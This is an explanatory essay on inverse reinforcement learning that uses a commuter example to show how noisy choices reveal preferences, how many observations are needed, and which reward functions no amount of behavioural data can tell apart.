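# Learning Preferences from Behaviour: Does More Trajectory Data Lead to the Right Answer, and How Fast Is Noise Separated from Preference?

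## What is being learned, and what counts as noise?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer expresses a goal as numerical rewards, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as it can. In IRL, the algorithm is given the behaviour and has to infer the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is closely related to revealed preference in economics. Researchers have applied IRL to subjects as different as animal behaviour and route planning.

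People make mistakes, and a record of their behaviour doesn't show which choices were mistakes. If a commuter who usually takes the ring road crosses the bridge one Tuesday, they may have wanted a change or missed the turning. Anyone inferring preferences from such a record needs a rule for how much weight to give that trip. Ideally, a long enough record would make the choice of rule matter less, but whether it does depends on what "noise" means, so the definitions come first.

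### The commute as a decision problem

Suppose a commuter drives from home to the office every morning. A *state* is the situation in which a choice comes up, which in this example is the junction the car has reached, plus the time and the traffic if those matter. An *action* is one of the options available in that state, such as turning onto the bridge. The *transition probabilities* T(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the state includes only the car's location, turning onto the bridge always leads to the bridge, but if it also includes traffic, the same turn can lead to a clear bridge or a jammed one.

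The *reward function* r(s, a) represents the person's preferences by assigning a number to each pair of state and action. For the commuter, let it be minus the minutes each stretch takes, with further deductions for hills, traffic lights or anything else they dislike. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. For a trip that takes less than an hour, γ can be set to 1. The whole model is called a Markov decision process. A *policy* π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one morning's drive for the commuter.

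One more quantity does most of the work. The *action value* Q*(s, a) is the reward for an action now plus the best that the person can expect afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, b),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions b. If the bridge takes 10 minutes and the fastest street beyond it another 20, turning onto the bridge has a reward of −10 and an action value of −30. The commuter chooses by the −30. A learner who wants the −10 has to pull the two apart, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this separation of immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of the field.

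*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem in its modern form: find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a model of its environment and measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs. Rudolf Kalman had posed a narrower version for control systems in 1964. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms. Two need the agent's entire policy as input, and the third needs only a finite set of trajectories.

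Learning the commuter's reward is more useful than copying their turns when the road map changes. If the bridge closes, a table of past turns is no help, but a learner who knows what the commuter minds about a journey can work out the new route.

### The noisily rational model

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, an assumption that a single mistake can break. Suppose the commuter takes the ring road on Monday and the bridge on Tuesday, from the same junction in the same traffic. If both choices were optimal, their action values must be exactly equal. So even if the commuter took the bridge only because they missed the turning for the ring road, the assumption rules out every reward function under which the ring road is better.

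The usual repair is to let people choose better actions more often, without requiring the best one every time:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

with the sum over all available actions b. This is the *noisily rational* model, and λ is the *noise level*. Suppose the ring road is two minutes better than the bridge. At λ = 1 the commuter takes it on 88% of mornings, and at λ = 4 on 62%. At λ = 0.25 the bridge turns up about once in 3,000 mornings. As λ falls to zero the person always takes the best action. As λ grows without limit every option becomes equally likely whatever the rewards are, and the behaviour carries no information about preferences at all. (In the literature the letter β sometimes stands for λ and sometimes for 1/λ, which is a reliable source of confusion.)

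In the model, larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. At λ = 4, the commuter picks a road that is two minutes worse 38% of the time, and one that is twenty minutes worse less than 1% of the time. So how often a person makes a mistake is evidence of how much they mind it.

Noise in this model means whatever the reward function fails to account for, which includes more than true slips of the hand. The largest published application as of 2023, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), learned travellers' preferences from recorded trips on a road network of 200 million states. On a smaller set of metropolitan areas, its best model predicted the exact route of about 50% of car trips. Some of the misses are surely trivial, since a detour of one block counts as a miss. Others will be trips whose drivers had reasons that the road data leave out, such as a child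 to drop at school. The formula can account for such trips only through λ.

### Two kinds of noisy commuter

The formula above leaves open which Q goes into it, and two answers are in common use.

The first is the ordinary action value Q*. Skalse and Abate call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational. Such a commuter evaluates each turn as if they will drive perfectly afterwards, but then makes another mistake at the next junction.

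The second answer gives the commuter values that allow for their own future randomness. Formally, this person maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, entropy being a measure of how evenly they spread their choices over the options. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the attraction: with the entropy bonus in place, the learner can treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, and no recorded trajectory is impossible under the model. The resulting policy is called *soft-optimal*. It has the same exponential form as before, but a "soft" maximum replaces the hard one in the definition of value:

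V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

An example from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) shows how the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal commuters differ. The commuter has three 30-minute routes: the ring road, and two that cross the bridge and then split, one along the river and one along the high street. The Boltzmann-rational commuter sees two equal options at the first junction and picks each half the time, then does the same after the bridge, so the ring road gets 50% of trips and the other two routes get 25% each. For the soft-optimal commuter, the far side of the bridge has a soft value of −20 + λ log 2, where the λ log 2 is a bonus for having two equally good streets to choose from. With that bonus, the commuter crosses the bridge on two thirds of mornings and takes each route one third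 of the time.

Ziebart and colleagues count this in favour of the soft version, since routes of equal reward ought to be equally likely. They also note that in the other version the best route may not be the most probable. It isn't clear that people choose routes this way, though. A driver deciding between a bridge and a ring road may well take each equally often at the first junction, but a soft-optimal driver would cross the bridge more often if a mapmaker added a third, nearly identical street on the far side.

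Skalse and Abate offer a psychological reading in which a traveller may prefer a slow direct train to a faster route with tight connections, because one missed connection ruins the plan. The equation supports this only in part. The soft value of a state is never below its ordinary optimal value, so an extra way to go wrong never lowers the value of a route. The equation does add value to routes that offer several continuations of nearly equal worth.

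The soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models predict routes about equally well. On taxi trips in Pittsburgh, the routes that Ziebart and colleagues predicted with the soft-optimal model overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model. In the Google Maps study, with the richest reward model, the soft-optimal version was ahead by 0.2 percentage points for cars and behind by 0.6 for two-wheelers. The choice of model matters more for inferring preferences. Suppose a commuter takes the ring road on 50% of mornings and each of two other routes on 25%. On the Boltzmann-rational reading, the commuter is indifferent between the three routes, while on the soft-optimal reading they must prefer the ring road by λ log 2, which at λ = 1 is about 40 seconds of driving. Both readings fit the same record, so even ten thousand mornings of it would not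 show which is right.

### How a learner fits the model

*Maximum likelihood* is the most common method. The learner picks a candidate reward function, solves the planning problem to find the corresponding policy, and multiplies the probabilities that policy assigns to the recorded choices. The product is the candidate's *likelihood*. The learner then adjusts the rewards to increase the likelihood, and stops when no adjustment increases it further.

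In the soft version, with a reward that is a weighted sum of road features, the learner adjusts the weights by comparing how often each feature occurs in the data with how often the current candidate predicts it. If the commuter passes six traffic lights a trip and the candidate predicts nine, the learner raises the penalty on traffic lights. At the best fit, the two counts agree. Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights for 22 such features to trips by 25 taxi drivers. The resulting penalties can be read in seconds, with a fixed 1.4 seconds for every additional road segment.

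*Bayesian updating* considers many candidate reward functions at once. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before any data, multiply it by the likelihood, and rescale the results to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. Suppose the learner starts with equal probability on two hypotheses, that the commuter finds the ring road two minutes better or that the commuter is indifferent. With λ = 1, the probability of taking the ring road on a given morning is 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. The posterior for the first hypothesis is 64% after one ring-road morning and 85% after three. If the commuter then takes the bridge one morning, it drops to 57%.

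Ramachandran and Amir justify multiplying the mornings' probabilities together like this by assuming that the person follows one fixed policy and isn't trying things out to learn. A commuter in the first month of a new job violates both assumptions.

Maximum likelihood produces a single reward function, while a posterior also shows how many others fit about as well, which is useful when there are many. But computing a posterior takes a lot of computing power, and in 2022 Gleave and Toyer knew of the method being demonstrated only in fairly simple environments.

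### Three questions inside "does it converge?"

Ask whether the estimate converges as the trajectories pile up, and there are three different things the question could mean.

The first question, about behaviour, is whether the estimated *policy* approaches the real one, and it is the easy one to answer. Cao and colleagues estimate the probability that the commuter turns onto the bridge at a junction by counting the share of visits on which the commuter did so. This estimate is *consistent*, meaning that it converges to the true probability, provided that the commuter keeps coming back to that junction. The method gives no estimate for junctions the commuter never reaches.

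A reward function is *identifiable* if no other reward function would produce the same behaviour. In general, even a learner that knows the policy perfectly cannot determine the reward, because other reward functions would produce the same policy. For instance, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what the commuter does. Recent statistical work treats learning the reward separately from learning the behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the policy, then reconstructs a reward from it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures two errors, one in the predicted trajectories and one in the reward parameters.

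The last question is whether the learner's *behavioural model* is true. This model is the learner's assumption about how rewards turn into actions, including errors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a problem *well-specified* if some reward function in the learner's set would produce the person's real behaviour under the model, and *misspecified* otherwise. They don't assume that a true parameter exists, and they usually measure their second error against the parameter that would fit best with unlimited data. An estimate can approach that parameter very quickly without approaching what the person wants. Even a perfect fit would not show that the model is right about the preference. In the 50–25–25 commuter example, both models reproduce the mornings exactly, but at most one of them is right about what the commuter prefers.

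Skalse and Abate think models of human behaviour are usually misspecified. They say that a full account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, while the standard models assume little more than optimal behaviour plus noise.

A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. Random error, which varies in direction from one morning to the next, averages out as trajectories accumulate, but systematic error does not. Suppose the commuter crosses the bridge every day because they wrongly believe the ring road is still closed for repairs. The estimated policy will be nearly perfect within a few weeks, but each further morning will increase the probability the learner assigns to the commuter liking the bridge.

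## How does repetition separate a preference from random error in a single choice?

The simplest record a learner can have is one person making one choice again and again. Suppose the commuter reaches the same junction every morning, in the same traffic, and takes either the ring road or the bridge. The ring road is better by Δ minutes, counting everything that follows from the turn. Under the noisily rational model, only the ratio θ = Δ/λ affects behaviour, and the probability of taking the ring road is

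p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)).

A two-minute gap at λ = 1 and a 20-minute gap at λ = 10 both give θ = 2, so they produce the same behaviour. Repetition can therefore reveal at most θ. Converting θ into minutes requires a value for λ, so suppose for now that the learner has one, and that each morning's choice is independent of the others.

The learner may want to know which road the commuter prefers, or how strongly. These turn out to need very different amounts of data.

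### Which road does the commuter prefer?

The obvious method is to count the mornings and go with the majority. It fails if the commuter takes the bridge on at least half of n mornings. Any single record with k bridge mornings has probability p^(n−k) (1−p)^k, and when k is at least n/2 this is no more than (p(1−p))^(n/2). There are at most 2^n such records, so

P(majority wrong) ≤ 2^n (p(1−p))^(n/2) = (2√(p(1−p)))^n.

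Unless p is exactly one half, the number in the outer brackets is below 1 and the bound falls exponentially. At θ = 2, each extra morning multiplies the bound by 0.65. The rate of decline per choice is −log(2√(p(1−p))), which is about θ²/8 for small θ, so halving θ quadruples the number of mornings required. No method can avoid this 1/θ² growth. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that any procedure for telling a gap of θ from a gap of −θ with error probability at most α needs at least 4(1−2α)²/θ² choices.

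Bayesian updating gets to the same place. Let the learner start with equal probability on the true gap θ and on its reverse, −θ. A ring-road morning multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by p/(1−p), which equals exp(θ), so it adds θ to the logarithm of the odds. A bridge morning subtracts θ. The average gain per morning is

pθ − (1−p)θ = (2p−1)θ.

This average is the KL divergence between the commuter's real choices and the choices the reversed preference predicts. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. At θ = 2 the gain is 1.52, and three mornings bring the odds to nearly 100 to 1 on average. At θ = 0.1 the gain is 0.005, and reaching the same odds takes more than 900 mornings.

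The average makes the method look slightly more reliable than it is. After 920 mornings at θ = 0.1, the log-odds have a mean of 4.6 (odds of 99 to 1) but a standard deviation of 3.0, so about one record in fifteen still favours the wrong road.

Because every morning moves the log-odds by the same amount in either direction, the posterior always favours the option chosen more often. This no longer holds if some choices are more careful than others. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016), which studies how to combine answers from many workers, proves that majority voting coincides with maximum likelihood when all the workers have the same error rate and is less efficient when the rates differ. If the commuter is alert on Mondays and half asleep on Fridays, a good learner gives Mondays more weight.

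### How strong is the preference?

If the commuter takes the ring road on k mornings out of n, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is log(k/(n−k)). For 88 mornings out of 100, the estimate is 1.99.

The precision of this estimate depends on the *Fisher information* in a choice, which measures how sharply the probability of the observed choice responds to a small change in θ. Formally, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability. The slope is 1−p when the commuter takes the ring road and −p when the commuter takes the bridge, so

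I(θ) = p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

Information from independent choices adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is

SE = 1/√(n p(1−p)).

For 88 mornings out of 100 this is 0.31, which puts θ between about 1.4 and 2.6. *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2016) lists the conditions under which the formula holds. If different parameter values give the data different likelihoods, and the log-likelihood has a single peak, the estimate converges to the true value and its error approaches a normal distribution. No other unbiased estimator then has a lower variance, a limit known as the Cramér–Rao bound.

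The table compares direction and strength. The third column comes from the exponential bound, and the fourth gives the number of choices at which the majority's actual error rate drops to 1%.

| θ | Errors per choice | Choices for a 1% risk of the wrong direction (bound) | The same, actual | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 in θ | Choices for a standard error of 10% of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
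| 0.1 | 48% | 3,700 | 2,200 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 150 | 90 | 430 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 27% | 39 | 23 | 510 | 510 |
| 2 | 12% | 11 | 7 | 950 | 240 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3 | 1 | 15,000 | 600 |

When choices contain little noise, a few observations show which option a person prefers, but measuring how strongly they prefer it takes many more. At θ = 5, a single morning gives the right direction 99% of the time, but estimating θ to within 0.1 takes 15,000 mornings.

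The two terms in the Fisher information show why. Errors contribute (1−p)p², which is a fraction p of the total. So at θ = 5, the commuter takes the wrong road on 0.7% of mornings, and those mornings supply 99.3% of the information about strength. Until some errors turn up, the learner has almost nothing to go on. A commuter with θ = 5 has about an even chance of taking the ring road 100 times in a row, and after such a run the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. All the learner can reasonably conclude is that θ is above 3.5 or so. (The standard-error formula is no use at this point either, since it describes long records that contain a fair number of errors.)

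Noise helps measure the strength of a preference only up to a point. A standard error of 0.1 is excellent when θ is 5 but useless when θ is 0.1, because it is then as large as θ itself. The last column therefore shows how many choices are needed to reach the same percentage precision in every row. That number is lowest, at about 230, when θ is about 2.4 and the person errs 8% of the time. For a two-minute preference, this means a noise level of about 0.8 minutes. Much more noise obscures the commuter's preference, while much less produces too few errors to show its size.

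Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found the same trade-off in a simulation. Their learner had to estimate how much weight a diner gives to three features of a restaurant. For each comparison, it could consult any of 21 simulated teachers with the same preferences but different, known noise levels. Choosing the teacher whose answer was expected to improve the estimate most worked better than always choosing the least noisy teacher. The learner began with low-noise teachers, while it was still working out which restaurants were better, and moved to noisier ones as its estimate became more precise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, go further and prove that noisily rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about rewards than perfectly rational behaviour.

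The same asymmetry appears in human data. Xing analysed 31,854 judgments by 25 people about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. One judgment carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. A single judgment has to carry very little information about the size of the gap, because when either bar is equally likely to be closer, careful and careless people pick the left one equally often. Only repeating the comparison shows how consistent they are. Response times carried more information about the size of the gap, 0.035 bits, because people answered faster when the gap was large.

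Researchers also use Fisher information to decide what to ask. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies it to collecting human judgments of language-model answers, and scores a batch of comparisons by the determinant of its information matrix, the multi-parameter version of I(θ). The score discourages trivial comparisons, for the reason shown in the table's bottom row. Someone who only watches the commuter cannot choose which comparisons come up.

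### How noisy are real choices?

Asking people the same question twice gives a rough value for θ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

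If errors are independent and every comparison has the same p, two choices agree with probability p² + (1−p)². An agreement rate of 68% then implies p = 0.8 and θ of about 1.4, for which the bound gives 21 repetitions for a 1% risk of error. Agreement was 74% when participants had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", implying θ of about 1.7 and 0.9 respectively. The noisily rational model predicts this ordering, but with 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, the difference could easily be chance.

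The calculation depends heavily on independence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts, using two datasets, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. For the median annotator, more than half of such pairs were inconsistent in one dataset and about a third in the other. Some of these differences may be reasonable because the prompts were not identical, but the paper interprets many of the responses as not expressing a stable preference. If that is right, repeating the question many times produces a precise average of passing reactions.

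Dependence between choices also causes problems when the preference is stable. Suppose the commuter picks a road each Monday and sticks with it until Friday out of habit. Then 150 mornings contain only 30 separate choices, and a learner who uses n = 150 in the formulas will be far too confident.

### Laidlaw and Russell: preferences from uncertain decisions

So far, the commuter's mistakes have shown how strong the preference is. A person who never makes a random mistake can still reveal how much they care about something if the choices they face vary. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out how many choices this takes.

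Laidlaw and Russell's example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor sees the patient's records and test results, x, which imply a probability q(x) that the patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of c, failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1−c, and a correct decision has no loss. Laidlaw and Russell show that any set of four losses, one for each combination of decision and truth, reduces to a single number c between 0 and 1, as long as correct decisions are better than incorrect ones.

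For a patient whose chance of a heart attack is q(x), treating has an expected loss of c(1−q(x)) and not treating has an expected loss of (1−c)q(x), so the doctor should treat whenever q(x) ≥ c. A doctor with c = 0.1 treats everyone whose chance of a heart attack is 10% or more, and in effect regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The threshold c is the doctor's preference, which the learner has to infer.

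Laidlaw and Russell assume that the learner can calculate q(x) for every patient. The method is then to pick any ĉ that fits the record, meaning that it lies above the probabilities of all the untreated patients and no higher than those of the treated ones. Let ε be the error the learner will tolerate, δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and p_c the density of patients near the threshold, so that at least a fraction p_c ε of them fall within ε of c on each side. Then

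m ≥ log(2/δ)/(p_c ε)

decisions are enough. The proof takes only a few lines. The estimate is within ε of the truth once the record contains one patient just above the threshold and one just below. The chance that m patients in a row all miss one of these two windows is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−m p_c ε), and with the stated m this is δ/2. Adding the two windows gives δ.

If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and finding c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 370 decisions. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it takes about 3,700.

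No method can improve on the count above by more than a constant factor. Laidlaw and Russell compare two doctors, one with c = ½ − ε and one with c = ½ + ε, who differ only in how they treat patients whose probability lies between the two thresholds. Until such a patient arrives, the doctors' records are identical and no algorithm can tell them apart. So with fewer than log(1/(2δ))/(8 p_c ε) decisions, every algorithm has some case in which its estimate of c is off by ε or more with probability above δ.

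Suppose a perfect test tells the same two doctors whether each patient is having a heart attack, so that q(x) is always 0 or 1. Every doctor, whatever their c, now treats the sick and sends the healthy home. Since the two doctors' records are identical, for one of them any estimate has at least a one-half chance of falling on the wrong side of ½ and being off by at least ε, however long the record. Decisions without uncertainty show only that c lies between 0 and 1. This is a little like the commuter with θ = 5, except that the commuter will eventually make a mistake that gives information about θ, while the doctors' decisions will never narrow the range of c.

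Real doctors fall short of the ideal rule, and Laidlaw and Russell consider two ways this might happen. In both, the doctor picks the best decision rule from a limited set, such as the rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate.

If the learner knows which information the doctor uses, little changes. The learner replaces q(x) with the probability of a heart attack given blood pressure and heart rate alone. The doctor's decisions again switch at c, and the same number of decisions suffices. (The proof covers more general restrictions too, provided that raising c only ever turns treatments into non-treatments.)

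If the learner does not know which information the doctor uses, the problem is harder because a change in c and a change in the information used can produce nearly the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell still recover c exactly in the limit, but they need an extra smoothness condition, which limits how fast the disagreement between the doctor's rule and the best-matching rules from other sets can grow as c changes. The number of decisions sufficient to learn c now rises with 1/ε² for small ε, and with the richness of the set of possible rules. Some of this increase is unavoidable. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case in which two doctors use different information and have thresholds at least 2ε apart, yet disagree on only a fraction 20 p_c ε² of patients, so a learner has to wait for one of those patients to tell the doctors apart.

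The structure of the doctor's errors matters more here than their size. If the learner assumes only that the doctor is nearly optimal, with an expected cost within some fixed margin of the minimum, two different values of c can explain the same decision rule, and no amount of data can separate them.

Laidlaw and Russell argue that the noisily rational model can't describe people who are systematically wrong, because it treats suboptimal behaviour as random. They also find it implausible that a doctor would randomly decline to treat patients who are clearly having heart attacks. That seems fair for obvious cases, but in a large enough hospital someone will eventually misread a chart, and if a model doesn't allow for such errors, no value of c will fit the record. Their own model also makes a strong assumption, that the doctor judges the probabilities correctly. If a doctor thinks every risk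 is twice what it is, she will treat at half the intended threshold, and the learner will infer a preference from what is actually a misjudgment.

### Why one rate is 1/ε and the other 1/ε²

Halving the error in c takes twice as many decisions for an optimal decision maker but four times as many for the noisy commuter, because the commuter's standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The rates differ because a single optimal choice can rule out some values of c, while a noisy choice can only make them less likely.

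Suppose a road sign shows the day's delay on the ring road, which varies between 0 and 10 minutes, and the commuter still prefers the ring road by Δ minutes when there is no delay. A commuter who never errs switches to the bridge exactly when the delay exceeds Δ. If they take the ring road at a delay of 3.1 minutes and the bridge at 3.4, Δ lies between the two. Each new morning's delay may fall inside the remaining gap and narrow it. After n mornings, the gap is roughly proportional to 1/n.

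When choices are noisy, a commuter who leaves at 3.4 minutes may have done so by mistake, so the learner can't rule out any preference with certainty from one morning. It has to compare how often the commuter makes each choice, and the error in those frequencies shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, show how one rate turns into the other as the noise falls. In their problem a person makes two-way choices between random options with d features, and the learner, who may know the noise level, wants the relative weights of the features to within ε. With rewards scaled so that a typical gap between options is about 1, the number of choices needed, apart from logarithmic factors, is about

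- dλ²/ε² when λ is above 1;
- dλ/ε² when λ is between ε and 1;
- d/ε when λ is below ε.

A rough count explains the middle line. When λ is small, the outcome is in doubt only for choices with a gap of about λ or less, which make up a fraction of about λ of all choices. Each of these carries information of order 1/λ² about the weights, so n choices carry about n/λ, and the squared error is about λ/n. Once λ drops below ε, the noise blurs the switching point by less than the precision the learner wants, so the person's errors make practically no difference.

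The 1/ε² in Laidlaw and Russell's harder case arises because patients whose cases could distinguish the competing explanations are very rare. That doctor makes no random errors either.

A learner who could set the delay on the road sign would do much better than either rate. With an error-free commuter, it could try 5 minutes, then 2.5 or 7.5, and halve the remaining range every morning. *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (Chung, Sadler and colleagues, 2016) describes what happens when the answers contain errors. If each answer is wrong with the same fixed probability, below one half, adaptive halving still makes the squared error fall exponentially in the number of questions n. Fixing the questions in advance and repeating each one makes it fall exponentially only in √n. A noisily rational commuter is harder to learn from because the answers become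 nearly random as the delay on the sign approaches Δ. A learner with only recorded trajectories can't set the sign, so it depends on close decisions appearing in the records, where each choice also determines which choices come next.

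## Which rewards can no amount of data tell apart?

Suppose the learner has watched the commuter long enough to know their policy exactly, and has the right behavioural model, including the noise level and the discount factor. No statistical error remains, but many reward functions still fit. How much this matters depends on where the learner intends to use the inferred reward.

### What perfect behaviour reveals

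If a commuter who never makes mistakes always takes the ring road instead of the bridge, the learner can infer only that Q*(s, ring road) is at least as large as Q*(s, bridge). Every junction adds more inequalities. A constant reward function satisfies them all, because it makes every action equally good. So does a reward function that gives one for the action the commuter takes in each state and zero for any other action. Cao and colleagues use examples like these to show how little optimal behaviour reveals about the reward.

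Moving the commuter to another city wouldn't eliminate the constant reward either. As Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an indifferent person may do anything, including what a person with strong preferences would do. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore classify some people who do care as indifferent, so Amin and Singh require a correct answer only when the person isn't indifferent.

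Noise turns the inequalities into equations. Under the soft-optimal model, any two actions a and b in the same state satisfy

λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

The learner can calculate every gap of this kind from the exact policy. For example, an 88% share for the ring road at λ = 1 implies a gap of two minutes. But the learner can't tell from the policy alone how much of a gap comes from immediate rewards and how much from future ones.

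### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much this leaves open. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward function

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function. Every reward function that produces π has this form for some v.

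The last claim holds because a soft-optimal policy satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Substituting for Q and solving for f gives the formula with v = V.

In the other direction, pick any v, compute f from the formula, and put v into the equation for the soft value. The quantity f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s), so the soft maximum is

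λ log Σ π(a | s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equation, and it remains to show that nothing else does. Let V be any solution and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting V into the equation gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) g(s′)),

with the outer sum over actions and the inner sum over next states. The right-hand side is an average, so it can't exceed exp(γ max g). At the state where g is largest, this means max g ≤ γ max g, and since γ is below 1, max g can't be positive. The same argument at the state where g is smallest shows that min g can't be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy that goes with f is π.

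Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s). A road network with 200 million states, like the one in the Google Maps study, would have 200 million free numbers if nothing else restricted the rewards. One degree of freedom is always harmless, since setting v(s) = c in every state only adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, but the others remain undetermined however many trajectories are collected.

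Setting v to zero gives f = λ log π, the reward function of someone who likes each action for its own sake and values every future equally. A reward of this form fits the behaviour of any soft-optimal person. For the commuter who takes the ring road 88% of the time, it assigns −0.13 to turning onto the ring road and −2.12 to turning onto the bridge, and the rest of the drive doesn't affect the choice. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption.

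### A commuter who can work from home

The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions. Suppose the commuter now works either at home (state 1) or at the office (state 2), and each day chooses whether to *stay* or *switch* the next day. The learner is given λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and has found that the commuter is equally likely to stay or switch in each state.

With v = (0, 0), every reward is log ½, or −0.69, and the commuter is simply indifferent. With v = (10, 0), the formula gives

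- staying at home: −0.69 − 9 + 10 = 0.31;
- switching from home to the office: −0.69 − 0 + 10 = 9.31;
- staying at the office: −0.69 − 0 + 0 = −0.69;
- switching from the office to home: −0.69 − 9 + 0 = −9.69.

This commuter gets 9 more for leaving home than for staying there, and loses 9 by going back. They still leave only half the time. Being at home is worth 10 more than being at the office, because the bonus for leaving is still there to collect, and 10 tomorrow is worth 9 today. This difference of 9 in future value exactly cancels the difference of 9 in immediate reward.

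So a learner can't tell a person with no feelings about moving from one with strong feelings that happen to balance. The two behave differently once something changes. The table gives the chance of leaving home, followed by the chance of leaving the office. The last column shows the same case with a leaving bonus ten times as large.

| Situation | v = (0, 0) | v = (10, 0) | v = (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
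| As observed | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Car fails on 10% of attempts to leave home | 50%, 50% | 62%, 61% | 99%, 99% |
| Discount factor of 0.8 | 50%, 50% | 73%, 27% | over 99.9%, under 0.1% |
| Last choice before the job ends | 50%, 50% | over 99.9%, under 0.1% | over 99.9%, under 0.1% |

The unreliable car makes leaving more attractive because a failed attempt earns the bonus and leaves the commuter at home, where they can earn it again. A lower discount factor makes the bonus count for more relative to the later loss from returning. On the last day, the commuter has no future rewards or losses to consider, so they take the larger immediate reward.

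### Potential shaping

The part of the formula that depends on v is a version of what researchers call *potential shaping*. Cao and colleagues connect their theorem to a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that adding v(s) − γv(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′ never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is visible if you add up the extra payments along a trajectory:

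[v(s₀) − γv(s₁)] + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + … = v(s₀).

Everything after the first term cancels. All trajectories from the same starting point receive the same total, so no choice between them is affected.

Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds for any transition probabilities because their reward depends on the state the person actually reaches. Cao and colleagues' formula instead averages over the next state using the *old* transition probabilities, and that average stays fixed when the car starts to fail. An unreliable car could therefore separate the predictions in the table without contradicting Ng, Harada and Russell's result.

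In the example, the possible rewards differ in what the commuter earns on a morning when they try to leave and the car won't start. They earn 9.31 if the bonus is for trying to leave, but 0.31, the same as for staying, if it is for actually leaving. In the second case, they still make every choice 50/50, however often the car fails. No attempt failed while the car was reliable, so no amount of data from that time can show which the bonus is for.

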